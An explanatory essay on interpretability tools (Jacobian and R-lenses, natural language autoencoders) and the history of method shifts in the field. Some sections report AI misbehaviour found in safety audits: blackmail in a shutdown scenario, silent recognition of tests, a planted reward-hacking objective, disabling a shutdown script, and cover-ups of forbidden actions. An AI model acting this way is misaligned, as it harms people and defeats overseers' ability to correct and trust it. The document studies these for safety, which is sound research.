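The last step of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by an *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the logits. In 2020, a writer known as nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to earlier layers:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

This *logit lens* gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a 12-layer model receives the input "A B C A B". The token "C" enters the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and ranks first only at the final layer.

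The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a word in the same direction. This is roughly true near the end, where few layers remain to change the stream, but often false earlier. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the output layer uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". Suppose also that a middle layer represents a spider in the second coordinate, and later layers move this information to the first. If the middle layer's activation is $h = (0, 2)$, the logit lens gives "eight" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0, even though the activation represents a spider.

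Belrose and colleagues' *tuned lens* learns a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U (W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one, which is the wrong goal for seeing the intermediate steps. If the model is about to answer "eight", training pushes the lens to read "eight" from an activation that so far contains only "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the output in this way.

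### Averaging over a thousand prompts

Their alternative, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how each number in one vector responds to small changes in each number of another. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer, both at that token and at every later token $t'$, and took the average:

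$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. In the example above, the later layers exchange the two coordinates, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J h = (2, 0)$$

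and the lens correctly reads "spider". If the later layers changed nothing, $J$ would be the identity matrix and the result would be the logit lens.

A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both the word an activation stands for and how that word is used in the prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening the activation for "spider" might mainly make "eight" more likely, and in a question about homes it might make "web" more likely. Across many prompts, these effects fall on different words, while a tendency to say "spider" at some later point recurs. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians from 1,000 prompts to isolate that tendency.

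Far fewer prompts may be enough. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, notes that 10 prompts worked almost as well in the original paper's tests and that even one worked fairly well. This is plausible because each prompt contains many tokens and therefore many contexts. The reviewer also attributes most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens.

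### From spiders to ants

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers the Jacobian lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the activation's coordinates along two words' directions. With $V = [v_s\ v_t]$ holding the directions for "spider" and "ant",

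$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Coordinates of $(3, 0.5)$ become $(0.5, 3)$, and the rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "6".

Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the two animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the two answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction also contains a little of "8", so that the animal swap changes the answer directly. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

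A second control tested whether the lens directions are special. The researchers estimated a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then split this direction into a sum of 25 lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

| Swapped part | Share of the direction's variance | Answers that changed as predicted |
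|---|---|---|
| Original lens directions | – | 60% |
| Part made of lens directions | About 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | About 85–90% | 6% |

So a small part of the activation accounted for most of the effect on the answer, which is much better evidence than a plausible list of words.

But the model doesn't use every word the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the lens, suggests that the model has two routes for using the same fact, one for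 automatic processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across many layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to hold in its activations.

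Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the "global workspace", which in one neuroscientific theory makes a few pieces of information available to many brain processes at once. The practical value of the lens does not depend on that comparison.

### Words for blackmail, fakery and reward

The lens also picked up high-level concepts. In one safety test, an AI assistant reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the mention of the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the mention of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised that it was being tested.

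To see whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". The share of responses in which the model openly called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180.

The reviewer points out that removing the direction for "test" may stop the model from *writing* "test" in its reasoning, which may in turn change how it acts. The rise in blackmail therefore doesn't isolate the effect of silent recognition, though the reviewer still expects silent recognition to have some effect.

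In another case, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic, and the model ignored them in its answer without saying why. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). The reviewer had not thought of this explanation and considered the case strong evidence that the lens can help people find hypotheses.

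Gurnee and colleagues also tested the model that Anthropic's teams had audited in 2025. Its hidden objective was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". It showed neither word in a version without the objective, and the logit lens missed both words in the version with it. The reviewer was impressed, but warned that narrow training of this kind tends to make a model represent its training topic all the time. A goal that arose by itself might leave fainter traces.

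A result from another model makes it harder to interpret such words. Researchers trained that model first on documents about cheating on programming tasks, then on the tasks themselves with reinforcement learning. Words like "fake" and "secretly" already appeared in the lens on ordinary coding requests before the reinforcement learning began, so they may partly reflect what the model had read rather than an intention to deceive the user.

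The clearest causal result comes from an experiment on honesty, in which Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupts a task to ask for reflection. When they then tested it without interruption, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but did not change the original model's score. On a second test of deception, removal reversed only part of the improvement.

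### Replications and single words

The reviewer and two students built a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, using 25 short prompts. They reproduced the translation results and found weaker versions of several others, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the result failed the control that had worked on Claude. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy or the model too weak, but doesn't rule out experimenter error. The reviewer still accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in directions that a lens can partly read.

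*J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. GPT-2 is tiny by 2026 standards and may do little multi-step reasoning, so the failure is better evidence about where the lens is useful than about the results on Claude.

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and many abstract ideas may not appear at all. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the reviewer's group found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to notice puns. This preliminary result suggests that a vocabulary of English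 words misses some of what the model represents.

A lens takes little compute to run. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of how much compute the lens needs, finds that monitoring a small set of words while a model writes adds almost no computation.

### Relevance propagation in early layers

The Jacobian lens mostly gave meaningless tokens in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens fails there. *R-lens* (2026) suggests that the lens was at least part of the problem, because errors build up as gradients pass back through many layers.

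The repair comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, the 2015 method that passes a fixed total of "relevance" back through a network. *AttnLRP* (2024) extended it to transformers, and *RelP* (2025) used it to approximate activation patching. The R-lens computes the Jacobian with three of its rules:

- When the model divides a vector by its size, treat the size as a constant. Otherwise, making the vector longer has no effect on the result, so the gradient in that direction is zero even though the vector matters.
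- When an MLP applies SiLU, which multiplies a number by a factor that depends on it, treat the factor as a constant.
- When the model multiplies two numbers, halve the gradient to each. For $2 \times 3 = 6$, multiplying each number by its gradient gives $6 + 6 = 12$, twice the actual output. Halving gives $3 + 3 = 6$.

The model's own computation stays the same, as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* confirms for its released lenses. Only the gradients differ.

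When a model was asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens direction. The R-lens gave no better readings than the Jacobian lens in the smallest models, and its advantage was greatest in the largest models.

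These results weaken the claim that the early layers are empty, but something may still change about a third of the way through the model. In a measurement that did not use a lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed in a mixture of two country names. The activation followed the mixture smoothly in early layers, then settled on one country from about 38% of the model's depth.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the *J++ lens* in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readings. It also uses the relevance rules and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and the lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

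### Asking a language model

A matrix can produce only a list of words. *Patchscopes*, a method from 2024, uses the language model itself to explain an activation. Barez and colleagues describe a prompt that repeats a pattern, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with the one under study, and the model continues the pattern by naming what the inserted activation contains. The method requires no training, but the model has never processed such an activation in that position and may distort it.

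*LatentQA* trains a model, called a verbaliser, to answer questions about activations. Pan and colleagues gave a model instructions such as "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" and saved its activations. They then trained the verbaliser on these activations, paired with questions about how the assistant would respond and answers that followed from the instructions. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced *activation oracles*, which answer a researcher's questions after training on a wider range of tasks.

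An oracle can sometimes guess the answer from the question without reading the activation, as when a researcher asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle confidently explained an answer about electronic locks with a made-up story about memorable brand names. Their minimal training recipe probably made this worse. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that verbalisers often reconstruct the original text from the activation and then reason about that text.

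Supervised training has another limit. Researchers need to know the right answers in advance, and for a model's hidden goals they usually don't.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided the need for answers by training two language models together. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation into a description, and the *reconstructor* $R$ turns the description back into an activation:

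1. Insert the activation $h$ into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's vector.
2. Let the verbaliser write a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which outputs a vector $R(z)$.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

The objective and the usual measure of success are

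$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and FVE is the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first taught it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and training the two models together raised it to 0.6–0.8. The researchers called the pair a *natural language autoencoder*.

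### What good reconstruction proves

A high FVE proves that the reconstructor can get information about the activation from the description, but not that a person reading the description will learn the same thing. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The two models could also develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

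Individual statements can still be false. For a text about Korean history, one verbaliser named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model believes.

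Variance is also an imperfect measure of importance. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a part with about a tenth of a concept direction's variance accounted for most of the direction's effect. An autoencoder with an FVE of 0.8 could in principle miss a part that small.

Interventions provide better evidence. In one test, Opus 4.6 was going to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to mice instead of rabbits, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the activation. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts succeeded and some produced odd text.

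In a second test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit doesn't mention which number to choose, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

Descriptions of activations can also lead to explanations that people can confirm with other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested early on that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

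### Silent awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description identified the setting as a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never mentioned being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark.

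The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers also steered the model towards and away from representations of being tested, which moved the measure in the expected direction. They then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, which lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though some differences were within noise.

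This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to recognising a test, but the percentages are not the model's own estimates. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 could raise them but not lower them. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly stated, because the randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare settings.

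### Finding a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI agent and asked it to audit a version of the model with the reward-model objective. The model's developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, then taught it to exploit 47 of them. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

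Agents with the autoencoder could do this without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed added chocolate, and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. It also gave no advantage when agents could search only the first stage of the training data, where they found the invented study almost immediately.

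The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the Oxford study. When it writes "reward-model bias", the phrase may come from the activation or from those weights. An auditor can use the clue either way, but the uncertainty about its source makes it weaker evidence of what the audited model was representing at that moment.

The results also depended on the layer. Text from an autoencoder just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while text from autoencoders two-thirds of the way through named specific biases but not the underlying idea. An auditor who doesn't know where a concept lies could choose the wrong layer and find nothing.

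The compute required limits how many layers and tokens one can try. Joint training for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and each activation requires hundreds of words of output. According to the review of the Jacobian lens, auditing agents with that lens did moderately better than those with sparse autoencoders and about as well as those with natural language autoencoders in some settings. The agents with the lens did much worse at explaining the language switching and reward hacking. The reviewer was not sure that the reference explanations in these tests were correct.

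### New families or variants?

Lenses differ enough from probes to count as a new family of methods, which began in 2020. A probe needs labelled examples of a property that someone has chosen, while a lens can show a word nobody was looking for, as in the prompt-injection case. Lenses could still be called a variant of probing. Alain and Bengio's probes predict a network's final classes from its intermediate layers, which is close to what the logit lens does, and the tuned lens is a linear classifier trained on activations, with the model's own predictions as labels.

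The tuned, R- and J++ lenses are variants of the logit lens. The Jacobian lens is harder to classify because it uses averaged gradients to estimate what an activation makes the model likely to say later, rather than what the model would predict now. But it returns the same kind of list, and the logit lens is a special case of its formula. Gurnee and colleagues call it a refinement of the logit lens, which seems right.

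Verbalisers also borrow from older methods. Patchscopes is a form of activation patching, LatentQA resembles a probe with sentences for labels, and a natural language autoencoder has a sparse autoencoder's objective but uses text instead of a dictionary. Barez and colleagues cover lenses, verbalisers and probes in a single chapter. However, none of the older methods has a language model write an open-ended description of an activation, so verbalisers are a second new family, dating from about 2024. Natural language autoencoders are a variant that doesn't need known answers.

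The date of that variant is uncertain. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design called "Consistency Lens" in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

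## What drove each shift

Researchers give several reasons for changing their interpretability methods. Some say that a control experiment discredited the old method, and others that AlexNet, BERT or GPT gave them a new kind of model to explain. Computation also got cheaper, new groups arrived with their own money and meeting places, and companies began to need answers about models they were about to release. Dates can help to choose between these explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect. If a cause was present for years without any effect, something else must also have been needed.

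The sequence from saliency maps to probes to circuits spans different groups of researchers, so part of each apparent shift is a change in which group was largest or most visible. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that saliency maps dominated in computer vision, while language researchers used them only occasionally and relied mostly on probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons.

### New models to explain

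Back-propagation had made saliency maps possible since 1986, and a similar technique appeared in 2010, but the maps spread only after December 2013. They may have spread then because AlexNet's success in 2012 led many people to use networks they could not interpret, though the only evidence for this is the timing. Computing requirements don't explain the delay, since a gradient map takes a single backward pass.

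BERT probably made probing much more popular, but it didn't start the practice, since language researchers were already probing recurrent networks in 2016, two years earlier. Many of these researchers had struggled for years to find an audience, but the BlackBoxNLP workshop began in 2018, the same year as BERT, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. The new models and venues arrived too close together to separate their effects.

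The case is clearest for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Olah's group had studied circuits in image models and switched to language models in 2021. The group began its first paper on transformers, which testingthewaters quotes at length, with GPT-3, Codex and similar systems, and warned that larger models leave more room for unexpected and harmful behaviour. As late as 2020, over three times as many papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. This count doesn't measure which interpretability methods people used, but it fits the view that language models redirected researchers who had previously worked on images.

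Language models later became tools for interpretability. A verbaliser is useful only if a model can write a good description, and few models could before about 2023. This may be why verbalisers appeared when they did, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### What failed controls changed

Olah has said that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which many people had begun to distrust. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven critical papers on saliency maps, six of them from 2018 to 2020, just before or around when he introduced the term. Criticism may therefore have contributed to the shift, but it can't be the whole cause. One of the seven papers dates from 2016, yet integrated gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad all appeared the following year. Olah was already studying individual neurons in 2017, before the best-known test of saliency maps.

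Probing has a similar history. Alain and Bengio saw in 2016 that a probe could do well on an untrained network, and in 2018 other researchers reported that some probes extracted more from random representations than from trained ones. Probing still kept growing for at least another year. Language researchers had begun to intervene on activations by 2018, before control tasks existed, although Elazar and colleagues later designed their deletion test to answer such criticism of probing.

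Madsen and colleagues describe the field as "oscillating between proposing new explanation methods and debunking them". This fits the literature, but people often kept using methods after they were debunked. Banks kept using attribution, and researchers kept using activation patching after circuits turned up in random networks too. People seem to abandon a criticised method mainly when they already have an alternative. Olah had his studies of neurons, language researchers had interventions, and the people who gave up on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025 had probes. That pattern rests on three cases, so it may be a coincidence.

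### How "mechanistic" came to name a community

In its strict technical sense, "mechanistic" describes research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify three other uses of the word: any research on a model's internals, any research by members of a particular community, and interpretability research in general. The technical boundary was hard to maintain. In an influential 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a fact-editing method that also uses patching. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste.

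Many members of this community came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, because they worried that AI might threaten human survival. Since 2021 a training programme called MATS has brought in many of them, and charities linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) have given millions of dollars in grants. Until mid-2023 members mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

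Language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, objected in 2023 that a paper on controlling models through their representations had ignored about five years of research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Publication dates often support the complaint. For example, Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had used it on neural networks in 2020.

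The newcomers also produced new results. Earlier studies had catalogued what single attention heads do, while the work on induction heads explained how two heads work together, which excited many language researchers. The two groups neglected each other's work. Many language researchers did not know that the forums existed, and Nanda conceded at a 2023 panel that his community had not engaged with the specialised language venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe blame the newcomers for much of the confusion over terms but also credit them with the field's new popularity.

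This split helps explain why old methods could return as new ones, and why they attracted many more people the second time. But people worried about AI risk had gathered on LessWrong for about a decade before 2021 without doing much work of this kind. GPT-3, and then funding, turned their concern into a research field.

### Ten months of sparse autoencoders

Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, says that people treated SAEs as the whole of interpretability from roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, about the time between Anthropic's demonstration of a Claude model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge and Google DeepMind's negative results. He recalls junior researchers baffled by the idea that other approaches might exist. In August 2024 he publicly called the convergence on SAEs premature, because they had no record of successes that justified neglecting the alternatives. The Golden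 Gate demonstration, for example, had not compared SAEs with simply asking the model to talk about the bridge.

The reference list of Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper supports the claim of a sudden rush to SAEs. They cite seven works from 2018 to 2023 on sparse coding in language research before the boom, and eleven follow-ups to Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, all from 2024. Because the list is selective, these numbers show only the direction of the change. Other work continued in 2024, including probes for sleeper agents and stricter tests of circuits, so the convergence was mostly within the newer community.

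Cheaper computation explains the later sparse dictionaries with millions of entries, but not why the boom began when it did. Researchers had already applied sparse dictionaries to word vectors in 2017 without causing a boom, and the main dictionary in Anthropic's 2023 paper was small enough that they could have afforded it years earlier.

The 2022 work on superposition gave people a reason to think they had to separate features before they could study anything else. Cammarata recalls that the field started by studying networks directly and fell back on decomposing them because they looked like tangled knots. He adds that he and Olah only ever showed one circuit as an example of superposition, and that he knows of no second published example. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had hoped SAEs would make any activation interpretable, which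 is compatible with Cammarata's account of the motive.

Anthropic's prestige probably explains why so many people who agreed on the problem also chose the same solution. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the community often focuses on Anthropic's work, and they give SAEs as an example. Potts argues that this is more likely in a field without agreed benchmarks, where well-known groups get attention for whatever they do and everyone else has to justify their assumptions.

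### Whose criticism counted

Potts also claims that negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until influential insiders began to make them. The order of events in 2025 partly supports this. AxBench appeared in January, but many researchers turned away from SAEs only around the time of DeepMind's announcement in March.

However, insiders had criticised SAEs earlier without much effect. When Bushnaq complained on LessWrong in 2024 about how poorly SAEs reconstruct activations, Nanda and Leo Gao, whose team had built the SAE for GPT-4, both largely agreed, but the boom continued. Outsiders did sometimes have influence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks Potts among the people who had made its points earlier and influenced the team.

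Two months is also too short to separate the influence of DeepMind's reputation from that of growing evidence. The March results were informative in their own right because they contradicted the team's prediction. One episode is not enough to settle Potts's claim.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that when a large team stops working on a method it has invested in, other researchers learn something about the method and about where attention and jobs are likely to go.

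SAEs did not disappear. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 present a new variant and call SAEs a "valuable tool".

### Two teams change their aims

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved over the previous year from reverse-engineering networks to "pragmatic interpretability". It now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tests that stand in for the real goal. The team says it changed direction because AI had advanced enough for researchers to study problems that used to be hypothetical, and because it was disappointed with its own results. It had spent much of 2024 making SAEs more accurate at a given sparsity, and later could not say what a somewhat lower error was good for.

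The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a simple steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than the simple vector. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also cites the audit to argue for the change. But Nanda's team had given SAEs lower priority before the audit took place in September 2025, so the audit may have confirmed that decision but could not have prompted it.

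Sometimes the team didn't need access to a model's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing the steps down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI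 found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

Both teams therefore point to a practical need. The same need had helped to revive probes from 2022, before SAEs had disappointed anyone. But a need for safety doesn't by itself favour one method, since Olah's group had cited harmful and unexpected behaviour in 2021 as a reason to reverse-engineer transformers. By 2025, researchers had concrete cases to work on, and simple tools did well on them. The need and the disappointment with SAEs both contributed to DeepMind's turn, while Lindsey mainly cites the need. Both accounts come from people explaining their own decisions afterwards, so they may make those decisions seem neater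 than they were.

### The case for ambitious reverse engineering

Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The DeepMind team argued that an additional researcher would usually do more good on practical problems, but it did not ask everyone to give up that vision. The team's members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs.

One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a more specific problem with judging interpretability by benchmarks. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, so researchers may end up pursuing work that beats a baseline rather than work that produces understanding. This risk is real when the task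 is to steer a model towards a known concept, but smaller when the task requires understanding, such as finding a hidden goal. The DeepMind team recommends tasks of that kind too.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts adds that neural networks and number theory both once seemed irrelevant, but concedes that interpretability had no clear safety success. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, a month after the essay, is a better example of success, although it used a simple method.

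*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because information is hidden, since researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. The paper expects a mathematical theory of how networks learn to emerge eventually, and compares that theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such a theory would mostly describe averages and totals, so it would support the study of particular mechanisms without replacing it.

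Cammarata most directly challenges the reason researchers stopped studying the network's own neurons. He retrained the original Inception with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. If language models are similar, researchers gave up on studying neurons too early, though readable neurons alone do not explain a whole model.

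Olah's group hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering might reveal safety problems in models that did not exist yet. Probes and steering vectors can't easily serve that original purpose, because someone has to name the concept first.

### Why new methods keep failing an old test

Whatever their aims, researchers have repeatedly found that a popular method also "explains" networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues list examples for attribution, probing, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction. The test came about five years after gradient maps for deep classifiers, but little more than a year after the SAE papers of 2023. To make it routine, they propose running the same method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, and computing

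$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, $p = 8/101$, or about 0.08. A small $p$ means random networks rarely do as well.

They applied this test to three kinds of probes, with 100 random copies each. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the trained network was not detectably different from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. For the locations of places, the token embeddings of a small language model alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

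The words in the input already carry a lot of information, and layers with random weights pass much of it on. A probe can correctly detect this information, but researchers would be wrong to conclude that training put it there.

Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which they call *non-identifiability*. In their example, units $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, as does a circuit with only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 rules out the circuit with only $B$, because the network outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. The corresponding test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, which leaves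 the circuit with both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

This is a good account of why circuits are ambiguous, but it explains the probing results less well, because an explanation could be the only one that fits and still describe information that was already in the input.

Neither problem explains why each group of researchers had to rediscover the failure. Méloux and colleagues note that people introduced remedies such as random baselines for one method at a time. The community split probably made this worse, since newcomers who did not read the older literature did not learn about its controls. Researchers also tend to introduce methods with convincing examples, which Madsen and colleagues call "empty arguments" because nobody knows what a true explanation looks like. The effort required is a poor excuse for leaving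 out the test, since twenty random copies are enough to reach a $p$ below 0.05 and, for most methods, the test doesn't require retraining the model.

### The causes compared

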